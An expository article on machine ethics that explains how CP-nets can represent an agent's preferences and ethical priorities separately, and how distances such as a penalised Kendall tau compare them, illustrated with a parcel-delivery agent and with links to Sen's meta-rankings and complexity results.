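# Comparing an Agent's Preferences with Ethical Priorities: CP-nets, Preference Distance, Game Theory and Machine Learning

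## Why keep an agent's preferences and its ethical priorities apart?

Machine ethics, a branch of artificial intelligence research, studies how to build ethical requirements into the decisions machines make. In a series of papers from 2016 onwards, Francesca Rossi, Andrea Loreggia, Nicholas Mattei and Brent Venable proposed giving an artificial agent two models. The first represents subjective preferences, ranking the options by what the agent, or the person it acts for, would choose if nothing else counted. The second represents ethical priorities, ranking the same options by the requirements of morality, law or a professional code. The agent then measures the distance between the two rankings. If the distance is small enough, it acts on the preferences alone. Otherwise, it searches for a compromise that still ranks fairly high in its preferences and is acceptably close to the ethically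 best option.

*Building Ethically Bounded AI* (Rossi and Mattei, 2018) gives two everyday examples of the conflict behind the proposal: someone with tastes in food whose doctor has recommended a diet, and a driver who wants to get home quickly on a road with a speed limit. Knowing about the diet or the speed limit doesn't change what either person wants. Each therefore has two rankings of the same options, with different options at the top. An agent that plans the meals or drives the car faces the same conflict.

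To compare the two rankings, the agent needs them in the same form. The group writes both as CP-nets (conditional preference networks), a compact notation for the preferences of people who use decision software. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues described the notation in *CP-nets* (2011; first published in 2004).

### Priorities from outside

Rossi and Mattei call the second kind of ranking "exogenous priorities", and they include religious and business values as well as moral ones. Exogenous means that the priorities do not come from the agent's wants. If the patient's tastes changed, the doctor's advice would stay the same.

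Ethical priorities can be a person's own and still be separate from that person's preferences. In *Moral Preferences*, slides for a 2016 talk, Rossi drew each member of a group with both a preference ordering and an individual ethical ordering, alongside principles that the whole group shares. Someone's conviction that lying is wrong belongs in the ethical model even if nobody imposed it, because it serves as a check on what that person wants.

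The priorities also have authority over the preferences. *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (2018) states that the principles should override the decision maker's preferences when the two conflict. It is less clear that the procedure ensures this. In Rossi's 2016 slides, preferences determine the decision only when they are consistent with the ethical theory. By 2018, Rossi and Mattei require only that the preferences be "close enough" to the principles. This is a weaker condition because two rankings can be close and still conflict somewhere. The designer sets the thresholds that determine how much conflict the agent tolerates.

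### The alternative: one utility function

The obvious rival is a single utility function, a formula that gives every outcome a number, with the ethics already inside it. The agent picks the outcome with the highest number. For the driver, the formula might be

$$U(o) = u(o) + \lambda\, e(o)$$

where $u$ counts the minutes saved, $e$ is 0 for lawful driving and −1 for speeding, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the law. Set $\lambda = 20$. Speeding that saves ten minutes scores 10 − 20 = −10, against 0 for keeping to the limit, so the car keeps to the limit. Speeding that saves thirty minutes scores +10, and the car speeds. A larger $\lambda$ raises the price of breaking the law, but unless something caps the benefit there is always a price.

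The override alone does not require an agent to keep two models. A designer could rank outcomes by $e$ first and use $u$ only to break ties, which would give one ranking in which the law always takes priority. In 2016 slides, Rossi considered merging the moral and preference orderings into one, with priority to the moral ordering.

A ranking that merges preferences with ethical priorities doesn't record why each option stands where it does. If a car ranks 50 km/h above 80, its owner may respect the speed limit or may just like the view. The difference matters only when the limit changes, and by then nobody can recover the reason from the ranking. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made a similar complaint about economic theory in 1977, in a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces. He objected that economists gave each person one preference ordering and took it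 to represent the person's interests, welfare, moral opinions and actual choices. Sen thought that someone with no use for the distinctions between these "must be a bit of a fool".

The same complaint now arises in AI. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, observes that strategies for aligning AI systems with human values tend to treat preferences as concrete expressions of values, so a system that is aligned with people's preferences counts as aligned with their values. Philosophers increasingly doubt this assumption. The diet case shows why, because a system that learned only what the patient likes to eat would not reflect the doctor's advice.

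According to *Preferences and Ethical Priorities* (Rossi and Loreggia, 2019), modelling preferences and ethical priorities separately lets different parties supply the two models and leaves the designer free to decide how to combine them. Rossi and Mattei describe a film recommender for children that has both advantages. The parent provides examples of films the child may or may not watch, and the child's reactions supply the reward signal. A parameter moves the system anywhere between following only the parent's constraints and following only the child's rewards. If the parent becomes more lenient, the part learned from the child's reactions does not need retraining.

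According to Rossi and Mattei, having two separate models also lets the agent calculate, before it acts, how far the user's preferences deviate from the ethical requirements, and suggest a more compliant option. The whole method depends on this calculation, which is only as good as the distance measure it uses.

Separation also has drawbacks. Someone must write or train the second model and choose a rule for combining it with the first. This rule is easier to see and debate than a weight like $\lambda$ inside a single utility function, but separating the models does not settle which rule to use.

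### Sen's ranking of rankings

The idea that a person has two preference orderings predates machine ethics. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's "ethical" preferences, which rest on impersonal social considerations alone, from the "subjective" preferences the person actually has. The blog post *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) points out that this distinction gives no basis for deciding which ordering to follow when the two require incompatible choices.

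Another reason Sen found the pair too limited is that one ranking of actions can be more ethical than a second and less ethical than a third, which a scheme with only one ethical ranking cannot express. In *Choice, Ordering and Morality* (1974), he proposed ranking the rankings themselves. Each ranking orders the same set of possible actions from best to worst, and a *meta-ranking* orders those rankings. On Sen's view, a morality is a meta-ranking.

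Sen's illustration in the 1977 essay "Rational Fools" uses four rankings of the same actions. Ranking A orders them by the person's own welfare, including the pleasure and pain of sympathy with others. B orders them by self-interest without that sympathy. C is the ranking implicit in what the person actually does, and M is the morally best ranking. One morality might order these, from best to worst, as M, C, A, B. Besides placing M first, this order implies that the person behaves better than self-interest would dictate, and that self-interest with sympathy is better than self-interest without it. Sen thought such comparisons mattered because real behaviour is often a compromise between morality and other aims, so we need to know how rankings that fall short of the best compare with one another.

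Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017), in *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, saw a way to compute this. Fix one reference network, the "moral CP-net" $M$, and choose a distance $d$ between networks. Then a network $P$ is more moral than a network $Q$ exactly when

$$d(P, M) < d(Q, M).$$

The meta-ranking follows from the distance, so nobody has to list all the possible rankings and compare them by hand. That would be impractical, since even ten options have 3,628,800 complete orderings.

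The shortcut has a drawback. Suppose a driver can keep to the limit, speed on an empty motorway, or speed past a school, and the moral ranking places these options in that order, from best to worst. Two drivers could each have preferences that differ from this ranking by one swap.

- Driver P ranks speeding on the motorway first, the limit second, the school last.
- Driver Q ranks the limit first, speeding past the school second, the motorway last.

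A distance that counts reversed pairs gives both drivers a 1, so they tie. Under a moral code, one might well rank below the other. P might be worse because P will in fact break the law, or Q might be worse because Q would rather endanger children than break a rule on an empty road. Sen's meta-ranking can express either judgement. It can also leave P and Q unranked, which no distance can do, because any two numbers can be compared. Weighting some reversals more heavily would break the tie, but the weights would then encode a moral judgement that somebody has to justify.

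Sen used closeness to a reference ranking for another purpose. In "Rational Fools" he imagined asking a person which of several rankings was nearer to his true welfare ranking, much as the police ask a witness which picture looks more like the suspect. He expected that reversing a strong preference would move a ranking further away than reversing a weak one, and he wanted to infer the strengths of the preferences from the answers. A plain count of reversals does not record those strengths.

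In a short typescript, *Morality as Meta-Ranking*, the philosopher Mario Bunge restated Sen's proposal formally and objected that it defines a value system rather than a morality, which he took to be a ranking of rules of social behaviour. If Bunge is right, a network that ranks outcomes could match a moral code in all its verdicts and still leave out the rules that produced them. This omission is a real problem for an agent that must explain its choices, but it matters less for one that only has to choose acceptably.

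### Options that nobody ranks

Preferences and ethical priorities commonly leave some pairs of options unranked. A *partial order* is a ranking that can leave pairs unranked. It must still be consistent, meaning that if option A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C, and no option is better than itself.

Rossi's slides give the example of a diner who prefers fish to meat, white wine to red if the main course is fish, and peaches to strawberries, in each case with the rest of the meal unchanged. The best meal is then fish with white wine and peaches. Fish with red wine and peaches has worse wine than fish with white wine and strawberries, but better fruit. The diner hasn't said how much wine matters relative to fruit, so these two meals are *incomparable*.

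Being incomparable is different from being equally good. If two meals were equally good, a slightly better peach in one would make that meal better than the other. If the meals are incomparable, they may remain so even with the better peach, because the preferences don't specify how to weigh fruit against wine.

Rossi describes an ethical theory in the same terms, as a function that takes a context and returns a partial order over actions, some of them incomparable. An option is *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other, and *maximal* if no other is better, a distinction Sen discussed in his 2016 lecture *Reason and Justice*. Suppose the doctor's advice ranks grilled fish and lentil soup above sausages but does not rank the first two against each other. Both are maximal and neither is optimal. The patient can choose between them by taste without going against the advice. So even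 if ethical priorities strictly override preferences, the patient can still use preferences to choose between the best options when the ethical ordering leaves them unranked.

### Rules or examples

Machine ethics has two broad ways to obtain an ethical ordering. In a *top-down* approach, people write explicit rules of behaviour into the machine. In a *bottom-up* approach, the machine learns right and wrong from examples. Rossi and Mattei classify the CP-net method as top-down and the film recommender as bottom-up.

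Rules are easy to inspect, but it is hard to write a complete set of them. Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) note in *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* that "don't lie" does not specify a machine's movements, so the machine must first work out which acts of communication would count as lying. They add that even when rules are codified well, applying them strictly sometimes produces an unacceptable result, and sometimes the rules do not cover a case because nobody foresaw it. Aristotle relied on a judge with the virtue of equity to correct or supplement the law in such cases, but how to give a machine anything similar is an open problem. Rossi concludes in her slides that full sets of rules work only in very narrow domains.

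Learning ethics from examples avoids the need to codify them but creates other problems. Loreggia and colleagues worry that a trained module may be unable to explain why it judged one action more ethical than another, and that biased or narrow data will produce biased or narrow ethics. Rossi adds in her slides that a machine that learns by observing people could miss basic principles altogether. These are reasons to prefer a readable ethical model where one is feasible, but they don't show that one is feasible outside narrow domains.

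### From a group project to "ethically bounded AI"

The research began with group decisions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, funded a project on them. Rossi's *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems* lists the partners: Rossi and Venable worked on preference reasoning, Joshua Greene on the psychology of moral judgement, John Tasioulas on moral philosophy and Brian Williams on robotics. Their 2016 paper started with people and machines that decide together by voting. A voting rule combines their preferences, but the result may violate every principle they hold. Greene and colleagues proposed replacing the voting rule with a "fusion" of values, ethics and preferences, in which preferences do not override principles. Rossi's project slides include "Morality as a distance between preference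 orderings" among the future directions.

Measuring the distance between CP-nets soon became the main line of research. In 2017 Loreggia and colleagues reported that, as far as they knew, nobody had adequately explored distance from a moral CP-net. *On the Distance Between CP-nets* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2018) defined such a distance and two faster approximations, and *CPMetric* (2018) aimed to train a neural network to estimate it.

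Rossi and Mattei then named the programme "ethically bounded AI" in a paper for the 2019 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They presented the CP-net method as one of two prototypes and listed their shared limitations. Each prototype uses one technique for both preferences and ethics, and it was unclear how to measure the deviation between, say, a set of written rules and a learned reward. Both prototypes concern a single agent, but a system assembled from ethically bounded parts may not be ethically bounded as a whole. Neither prototype addresses who decides which principles to include.

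## How does a CP-net represent preferences and ethical principles?

A CP-net records a ranking of very many outcomes in a few small tables. Take an agent that delivers parcels by car. Each trip involves three decisions, which are the *features* of the problem, and each feature has two values:

- R is the route: $r$ avoids the street with the school, $r'$ takes it.
- S is the speed: $s$ keeps to the limit, $s'$ breaks it.
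- D is the record of the delivery: $d$ is truthful, $d'$ is false.

An *outcome* gives every feature a value. In $rs'd$, for example, the agent avoids the school street, speeds and files a truthful record. Three features make eight outcomes, few enough to rank by hand, but twenty features would make 1,048,576.

The ethical network, E, needs only three lines, where $\succ$ means "is better than":

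$$r \succ r' \qquad s \succ s' \qquad d \succ d'$$

The company that runs the agent wants fast deliveries and accurate records. The school street is the short way, so the preference network, P1, is

$$r' \succ r \qquad s' \succ s \qquad d \succ d'$$

Each line is a *ceteris paribus* statement, a preference that holds when all other features are equal. The first line of E means that avoiding the school street is better than taking it if the speed and the record stay the same. It doesn't mean that every trip avoiding the street is better than every trip that takes it. Boutilier and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table would be better than a square one. He meant a round table of the same height, wood and price.

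### From three lines to an order over eight outcomes

A *worsening flip* changes one feature to a less preferred value and leaves the rest alone. One outcome *dominates* another if a chain of worsening flips leads from the better one down to the worse one. The whole order of E follows from its twelve possible flips:

| Outcome | Outcomes one worsening flip away |
|---|---|
| $rsd$ | $r'sd$, $rs'd$, $rsd'$ |
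| $r'sd$ | $r's'd$, $r'sd'$ |
| $rs'd$ | $r's'd$, $rs'd'$ |
| $rsd'$ | $r'sd'$, $rs'd'$ |
| $r's'd$ | $r's'd'$ |
| $r'sd'$ | $r's'd'$ |
| $rs'd'$ | $r's'd'$ |
| $r's'd'$ | none |

The best outcome is $rsd$, which breaches no duty, and the worst is $r's'd'$, which breaches all three. The eight outcomes form 28 pairs, and E ranks 19 of them. One outcome is at least as good as another in E only if it is at least as good on each feature. Each feature allows three such combinations (both good, both bad, or good against bad), so there are $3^3 = 27$ combinations. Eight of them compare an outcome with itself, which leaves $3^3 - 2^3 = 19$.

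The other nine pairs are incomparable. In one such pair, $r's'd$ means speeding past the school and recording it honestly, while $rsd'$ means driving impeccably and filing a false record. The first is worse on route and speed, and the second is worse on honesty. No chain of flips connects them, because each flip in E makes one feature worse, and getting from either outcome to the other would require improving at least one.

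Without ties, 48 complete rankings satisfy all three lines of E. Each is a *linearisation* of E, a complete ranking that respects the partial order and also ranks its incomparable pairs. Speeding past the school and the false record are incomparable because speeding is higher in some of these rankings and lower in others. Boutilier and colleagues proved that, in a network without cycles, a chain of flips between two outcomes exists exactly when every satisfying ranking puts the same outcome higher. Searching for chains therefore finds all the justified comparisons and no others.

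### What an arrow does

So far neither network has any conditions in it. Now suppose that the company changes its mind about speed. On the short route the agent has time to spare, so it may as well keep to the limit and protect the parcels. On the long way round it should still hurry. The statement about speed in P1 becomes two statements, one for each route:

$$r' : s \succ s' \qquad r : s' \succ s$$

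The preferred speed now depends on the route, and the graph of the network gets an arrow from R to S. R is then a *parent* of S. In general, a CP-net is a directed graph with one node for each feature, and every feature has a *conditional preference table*. The table has a row for each combination of the parents' values, and each row ranks the values of the feature. A row $u : x \succ x'$, where $u$ is a combination of parent values, means that

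$$u\,x\,y \succ u\,x'\,y \quad \text{for every assignment } y \text{ to the remaining features.}$$

The preference table for a feature with $k$ two-valued parents has $2^k$ rows, so ten parents require 1,024 rows. A CP-net is therefore compact only when its features have few parents.

The arrow does more than make one preference conditional. With the record held fixed, the four combinations of route and speed now form a single chain:

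$$r's \succ r's' \succ rs' \succ rs$$

In the original P1, $r's$ and $rs'$ were incomparable. In the conditional version, the school street at a legal speed is preferred to the detour at an illegal one. This preference is implied by two stated ones, one about speed on the school street and the other about the route. With the record included, the conditional version ranks 22 of the 28 pairs, up from 19 in the original, and only 14 complete rankings satisfy it.

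Violating a parent's preference is worse than violating a child's, so an arrow also gives the parent priority, an effect Boutilier and colleagues found somewhat surprising. This priority doesn't settle every comparison. In one of their dinner examples, the main course is the parent of the soup, and the soup is the parent of the wine. A meal with the wrong main course but a matching soup and wine is incomparable with a meal that has the right main course but the wrong soup for it and the wrong wine for that soup. The CP-net doesn't rank one violation higher in the chain as better or worse than two lower down.

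Someone who draws an arrow in an ethical CP-net to show that one preference depends on another may also rank one duty above another without intending to, so the network is worth checking for such rankings. This side effect matters little when the network represents tastes.

### Finding the best outcome

The best outcome is easy to find if the graph has no cycles. Features with no parents take their preferred values first. The other features follow in the order of the arrows, each taking its preferred value given the values already chosen for its parents. In the conditional version of P1, this gives $r'$, then $s$ because the route is $r'$, and then $d$, so the best outcome is $r'sd$.

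The same sweep works when circumstances fix some of the values. If the police close the school street, we set the route to $r$ and sweep through the remaining variables. The agent now prefers $rs'd$, in which it speeds. Boutilier and colleagues describe a system that uses this method to display medical records. A physician's CP-net specifies how to arrange scans and notes. When a reader opens or hides an item, the system fixes that item and sweeps again to rearrange the others.

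The sweep succeeds because changing the features one by one in its order leads from any starting outcome to the same final outcome, and each change either improves the outcome or leaves it as it was. The final outcome must therefore dominate all the others. An acyclic network with complete tables always has exactly one such outcome, and the sweep finds it in time proportional to the number of features.

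*More Complexity Results about Reasoning over (m)CP-nets* (Malizia, 2018) showed that deciding even one variable's value in the best outcome is P-complete. Computer scientists regard such problems as solvable in reasonable time but inherently sequential, so extra processors wouldn't help much. This only matters for very large networks.

Malizia also measures how far an outcome falls short by its *rank*, the smallest number of improving flips that leads from it to the best outcome. In an acyclic network with two-valued features, the rank equals the number of features on which the two outcomes differ. In E, it is the number of duties the outcome breaches, which looks like a natural score for ethical quality.

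When the network has an arrow, the score can put outcomes in the wrong order. In the conditional version of P1, the best outcome is $r'sd$. The outcome $rsd$ differs from it only in route, so its rank is 1, while $rs'd$ differs in route and speed, so its rank is 2. Yet $rs'd$ dominates $rsd$, because the company wants speed on the long route. Measuring ethical shortfall by counting flips from the ideal can produce the same error.

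### Why comparing two outcomes is harder

An agent often has to choose between two options, neither of them ideal. Comparing them is trivial if the CP-net has no arrows, because you can go through the features one at a time. Arrows make the comparison harder, because one feature may have to change and later change back so that another can change in between.

Boutilier and colleagues illustrate the problem with evening dress. Their dresser prefers black to white for both the jacket and the trousers, a red shirt if those two match, and a white shirt if they don't. Suppose a program has to check whether a black jacket with white trousers and a white shirt is better than a white jacket with white trousers and a red shirt. It starts from the second outfit and looks for a series of improving flips that reaches the first. If it changes the trousers to black, it can't reach the target, because no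 improving flip will change them back to white. If it changes the jacket to black instead, the jacket and trousers no longer match, so changing the shirt to white is an improvement and reaches the target. A program that tries the trousers first therefore has to backtrack. With many features, there can be a great many dead ends.

The difficulty depends on the shape of the graph. The results below are for two-valued features. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an *NP-complete* problem, but nobody knows how to find one quickly in every case. *PSPACE-complete* problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe they are harder than NP-complete problems.

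| Shape of the graph | Deciding whether one outcome dominates another |
|---|---|
| Tree (at most one parent for each feature, no cycles) | Linear time |
| Polytree (no loops even if the direction of the arrows is ignored), with a bounded number of parents | Polynomial time |
| At most one directed path between any two features | NP-complete |
| Several directed paths, their number polynomially bounded | NP-complete |
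| Any graph without cycles | NP-hard, membership in NP open |
| Cycles allowed | PSPACE-complete |

Boutilier and colleagues proved all the results for acyclic graphs except the linear-time one. Their method for trees takes quadratic time, and no method that writes out the chain of flips can do better, because the shortest chain may have quadratic length. *Probabilistic Conditional Preference Networks* (Bigot, Fargier and colleagues, 2013) reached linear time by working out how many times each feature can change, without listing the changes.

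The row for general acyclic graphs is open for a related reason. If features can have any number of parents, the shortest chain may be exponentially long, and even checking a proposed chain takes too long. The question was still open when Lukasiewicz and Malizia (2018) reviewed it in *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets*. The last row comes from *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* by Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014), first published in 2008. They also proved that deciding whether a network with cycles is consistent is PSPACE-complete.

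Loreggia and colleagues worry about what this means for ethics, because an agent may have very little time to decide which of two catastrophic options is worse. The worry seems right for large networks with many interlocking conditions, but it's easy to overstate for smaller ones. The delivery agent has eight outcomes and can store the whole order in advance. Even with twenty features, a computer can search all of the roughly one million outcomes. For polytrees of that size, this may be the better method, because the general polynomial bound that Boutilier and colleagues cite comes to about 20 billion steps when each feature has at most two parents.

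The agent can also ask whether ranking $o$ above $o'$ would be consistent with the network, which takes less computation than asking whether $o$ dominates $o'$. In an acyclic network, it can find at least one consistent order for any two outcomes in linear time. Repeating this for every pair sorts $m$ outcomes over $n$ features in time proportional to $nm^2$. Boutilier and colleagues suggest this for a shop that wants to show products in a sensible order. It is less suitable for ethics, because the sorted list would put the false record above or below speeding past the school when nothing in E justifies either order.

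### Which ethical theories fit?

Ethical theories can also be written down compactly as *constraints*, which restrict or score the values that features may take together. In their 2017 workshop paper, Loreggia and colleagues compared constraints with CP-nets and suggested which formalism suits which theory, but they didn't test these suggestions.

Hard constraints are either satisfied or not, so they suit a theory that sorts acts into permissible, impermissible and obligatory, as deontological (duty-based) ethics does. An act that violates a constraint is impermissible. If several acts satisfy all the constraints, each is permissible, and if only one does, it is obligatory. If the town's only rule were "no speeding on the school street", six of the eight outcomes would be permissible. If all three duties in E were hard constraints, $rsd$ would be obligatory and the other seven outcomes would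 be impermissible, with no ranking among them.

Soft constraints attach a score to each combination of values, and the designer chooses how to combine the scores. *Weighted* constraints attach penalties and add them up, which fits utilitarianism, since maximising utility is the same as minimising the total penalty. *Fuzzy* constraints attach scores between 0 and 1, and the lowest of these becomes the score for the whole outcome. Loreggia and colleagues recommend them for modelling the idea that an ethical violation in any one component should affect the whole option, and engineers already use them where safety is critical. CP-nets are the candidate for ethical theories that rank options without quantifying how much better one is than another.

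The differences appear once the agent has done something wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the penalties are 2 for taking the school street, 3 for speeding and 10 for a false record. The corresponding fuzzy scores are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and each duty the agent keeps scores 1.

| Outcome | Hard constraints | Weighted (lower is better) | Fuzzy (higher is better) | CP-net E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
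| $rs'd$: speeds on the detour | impermissible | 3 | 0.5 | better than $r's'd$ |
| $r's'd$: speeds past the school | impermissible | 5 | 0.5 | worse than $rs'd$ |
| $rsd'$: drives well, files a false record | impermissible | 10 | 0.1 | incomparable with both |

On the fuzzy view, once the agent is speeding, taking the school street is ethically no worse, which is hard to accept in this case. The weighted version ranks all three outcomes, but only because somebody decided that a lie is as bad as five trips down the school street. E avoids both problems and does not rank lying against the other outcomes.

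Loreggia and colleagues see it as an advantage that CP-nets need no numbers. People find it tedious to put numbers on their everyday preferences, and this objection may be stronger for moral requirements. CP-nets also handle conditional preferences well, which is useful because studies of dilemmas such as the trolley problem suggest that what people regard as ethical depends on context, sometimes for no clear reason. However, CP-nets can't represent every partial order, as soft constraints can, so a CP-net may only approximate the ethical ordering its designer has in mind.

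These matches concern the form of a theory's verdicts rather than the reasoning behind them. Loreggia and colleagues acknowledge this limit for Kant, whose tests for permissible action look nothing like a list of forbidden combinations of values. They suggest writing separate sets of constraints for specific domains, in which case the people writing the constraints would do the Kantian reasoning.

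### Duties that arise after a breach

Much of ethics and law deals with what to do once somebody has done wrong. For example, a firm that delivers late must tell the customer and pay a penalty. Logicians call such a requirement a *contrary-to-duty* obligation, and it causes problems for standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets*, use the example of a town of cat lovers to show a problem with standard deontic logic. The mayor forbids dogs. If there is a dog, there must be a fence, and if there is no dog, there must be no fence. Any fence must be white. In standard deontic logic, something is obligatory if it is true in every perfect world, where everyone does all they should. No perfect world contains a dog, so none contains a fence, and the logic cannot require the dog owner to build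 one. It only separates perfect worlds from imperfect ones, while the rule about fences distinguishes between two imperfect worlds.

A CP-net can make this distinction. Calegari and colleagues translate norms into tables as follows. An obligation becomes a strict preference for complying with it, and its conditions become parents. A *liberty*, where the law explicitly allows both an act and its omission, becomes indifference between two values. If no norm mentions a feature, its table stays empty, and outcomes that differ in that feature are incomparable. For dogs and fences, the result is a chain of four:

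$$\text{no dog, no fence} \succ \text{no dog, fence} \succ \text{dog, fence} \succ \text{dog, no fence}$$

The owner of a fenced dog has breached the main duty but is still ethically better off than the owner of an unfenced one. Calegari and colleagues prove that a duty, combined with a second duty that applies if the first is met and the opposite duty if it is breached, always gives a consistent CP-net. They also prove that the CP-net's order matches the norms' preference model, for a restricted language in which each norm requires or permits a single thing and "or" does not appear.

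The translation also distinguishes two kinds of permission. A rule expressly allows cats, while bobcats are permitted, if at all, only because no rule mentions them. Standard deontic logic treats the two cases alike, but the CP-net represents the first as indifference and the second as incomparability. This distinction is useful to an agent's designer because incomparability may mean that somebody forgot to write a rule.

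Using indifference to represent liberties is risky, though. Suppose that drivers are free to take the tunnel or the ring road, but headlights must be on in the tunnel and off on the ring road. In the translation, the tunnel with lights on is better than the tunnel with lights off, which is as good as the ring road with lights off. That is better than the ring road with lights on, which is as good as the tunnel with lights on. The first outcome is therefore better than itself, so no ranking satisfies the network. Boutilier and colleagues had warned about this pattern in 2004. The driver is really free to choose between the tunnel with lights on and the ring road with lights off, and this choice changes two features at once. Merging the two features into one would solve the problem but would require a larger table. Calegari and colleagues call their results preliminary, and a designer using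 their translation would have to check for such cases.

### What a CP-net cannot express

Under many moral codes, a false record is worse than any traffic offence on an ordinary delivery. No CP-net over R, S and D can represent both this ranking and the three duties in E. A CP-net directly ranks only the 12 of the 28 pairs of outcomes that differ in a single feature, and derives any other rankings from chains of these. A code that adds the ranking to E's duties agrees with E on all 12 pairs, so its CP-net would have to be E itself. But E leaves the false record incomparable with speeding past the school.

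Boutilier and colleagues present not specifying trade-offs as a merit when representing tastes, because the user doesn't have to take a position on them. It is more of a problem for ethics, since people consult ethical principles when duties conflict. An extension called TCP-nets lets the designer state that some features matter more than others. Goldsmith and colleagues note that their hardness results also apply to TCP-nets.

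Allowing cycles lets CP-nets represent more preference orders, but consistency is no longer guaranteed. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who wants red wine with meat and meat with red wine, and white wine with fish and fish with white wine. These preferences are coherent and leave two undominated meals, but no acyclic CP-net can represent them. An ethical rule that two records must use the same format, whichever of two formats that is, would have the same structure. Goldsmith and colleagues also cite a proof that, for two-valued features, acyclic CP-nets are compatible with only an exponentially small share of all complete rankings. Boutilier and colleagues, however, report that they had trouble inventing natural examples with cycles, because a cycle makes all its features equally important, which is rare in practice.

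The standard definition also requires completeness: every row must rank the values of its feature. If the company cares whether the agent plays music on the way and adds this as a feature, the ethical network must also rank music against silence, even though no ethical principle favors either. Allowing empty rows removes this requirement, and most of the results on dominance still hold. But there may then be many undominated outcomes instead of one, up to all $2^n$, and the sweep has to branch to find them.

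A table also doesn't record doubt. Loreggia and colleagues suggest that someone who is unsure what morality requires could use a probabilistic CP-net, which attaches a probability to each row. Bigot and colleagues show how to build one from many people's networks by setting each probability to the share of people who hold that preference. This treats the rows as independent. If half of a panel would choose $r$ and $s$ and the other half $r'$ and $s'$, the probabilistic network assigns a probability of 25 per cent to each of four combinations, two of which nobody on the panel holds.

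A CP-net doesn't represent magnitudes either. E is the same network whether $s'$ means driving 2 km/h or 60 km/h over the limit. Splitting speed into more values would let the designer rank slight speeding above reckless speeding, but not express that the gap between them is large.

The most serious limitation of a CP-net as an ethical model is that it cannot express an absolute prohibition. Suppose roadworks close every route except the school street. A sweep through E gives $r'sd$, which means driving past the school at a legal speed and recording it truthfully, and that seems right. Suppose instead that a faulty terminal can only file false records. The same sweep gives $rsd'$, so the agent drives with care and files the false record. If the code forbids false records absolutely, the agent should cancel the delivery, but nothing in E distinguishes this case from the roadworks, since in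 both one feature has its less preferred value.

A designer who foresees the problem can add a feature for whether to make the trip, and rank cancelling above going when the record would be false. The network would still only rank cancelling higher, so a procedure that accepts second-best outcomes might accept the false record anyway. Weighted constraints can give a forbidden value an infinite penalty. For CP-nets, the closest equivalent is to keep a separate list of hard constraints and look for the best outcome among those that satisfy it. This makes the search harder. According to Goldsmith and colleagues, checking that no other permitted outcome dominates a given one is PSPACE-complete in general, because the chain of flips between two permitted outcomes may pass through forbidden ones. Another definition rules out such chains and makes the check easy, but then some permitted outcomes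 that E ranks against each other become incomparable.

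## How is the distance between two CP-nets measured?

The standard way to compare two complete rankings is to count the pairs of options that they put in opposite orders. This count is called the *Kendall tau distance*. If one ranking is $a \succ b \succ c$ and another is $b \succ c \succ a$, they disagree about $a$ and $b$ and about $a$ and $c$, so the distance is 2. The maximum distance between rankings of $n$ options is the total number of pairs, $n(n-1)/2$, which occurs when one ranking is the reverse of the other.

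CP-nets rarely rank every pair of outcomes. The delivery agent's ethical network, E, for example, leaves 9 of its 28 pairs unranked. A distance between CP-nets therefore needs a rule for pairs that one network ranks and the other doesn't.

One option is to first extend each partial order to a complete ranking, called a linearisation. *Comparing and Aggregating Partial Orders with Kendall Tau Distances* (Brandenburg, Gleißner and Hofmeier, 2011) studies two distances of this kind. The *nearest-neighbour* distance is the smallest Kendall tau distance between any linearisation of one order and any linearisation of the other. It can be zero for two different orders, which makes it a poor test of agreement. The *Hausdorff* distance is the largest distance from any linearisation of either order to the closest linearisation of the other. It is zero only for identical orders, but both distances are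 hard to compute. Even when one of the orders is complete, the nearest-neighbour problem is NP-complete and the Hausdorff problem is coNP-complete, which is thought to be equally intractable. This difficulty is relative to the number of outcomes, which is already exponential in the number of variables in a CP-net.

### A penalty for unranked pairs

Loreggia and colleagues take a simpler route in their 2018 paper on distance. They go through the pairs of outcomes and charge a fixed penalty $p$ whenever only one network ranks the pair. For two CP-nets $A$ and $B$, each pair $o, o'$ contributes

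$$K^p_{o,o'}(A,B) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if both rank the pair the same way, or neither ranks it} \\ 1 & \text{if they rank it in opposite ways} \\ p & \text{if only one of them ranks it} \end{cases}$$

with $0.5 \le p < 1$. The sum over all pairs is KTD, the Kendall tau distance extended to partial orders.

Take E and a network $E_R$ that reverses only the preference about the route, so that $r' \succ r$ while $s \succ s'$ and $d \succ d'$ stay as they are. The 28 pairs divide up as follows:

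| Features on which the two outcomes differ | Ranked the same way | Reversed | Ranked by one network only | Ranked by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R only | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| S only, or D only | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R and S, or R and D | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| S and D | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |

The sum is $4 + 10p$, or 9 if $p = 0.5$. These figures, like all those for the delivery networks below, are hand calculations from the definitions, not results from Loreggia's group.

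The lower limit on $p$ ensures that KTD is a *metric*. A metric is zero only between identical things, is the same in both directions, and satisfies the *triangle inequality*, meaning that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Suppose that one order ranks $a$ above $b$, another ranks $b$ above $a$, and a third leaves them unranked. The distance between the first two is 1 directly and $2p$ through the third. If $p$ were 0.3, the detour would be only 0.6, which would violate the triangle inequality.

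According to *Kendall Tau Sequence Distance* (2019), Ronald Fagin and colleagues found in 2006 that the penalised distance between rankings with ties is a metric for $p$ from 0.5 to 1, only a "near metric" for smaller positive values, and not a distance for $p = 0$. At $p = 0$, a ranking that ties everything would be at distance zero from every other ranking.

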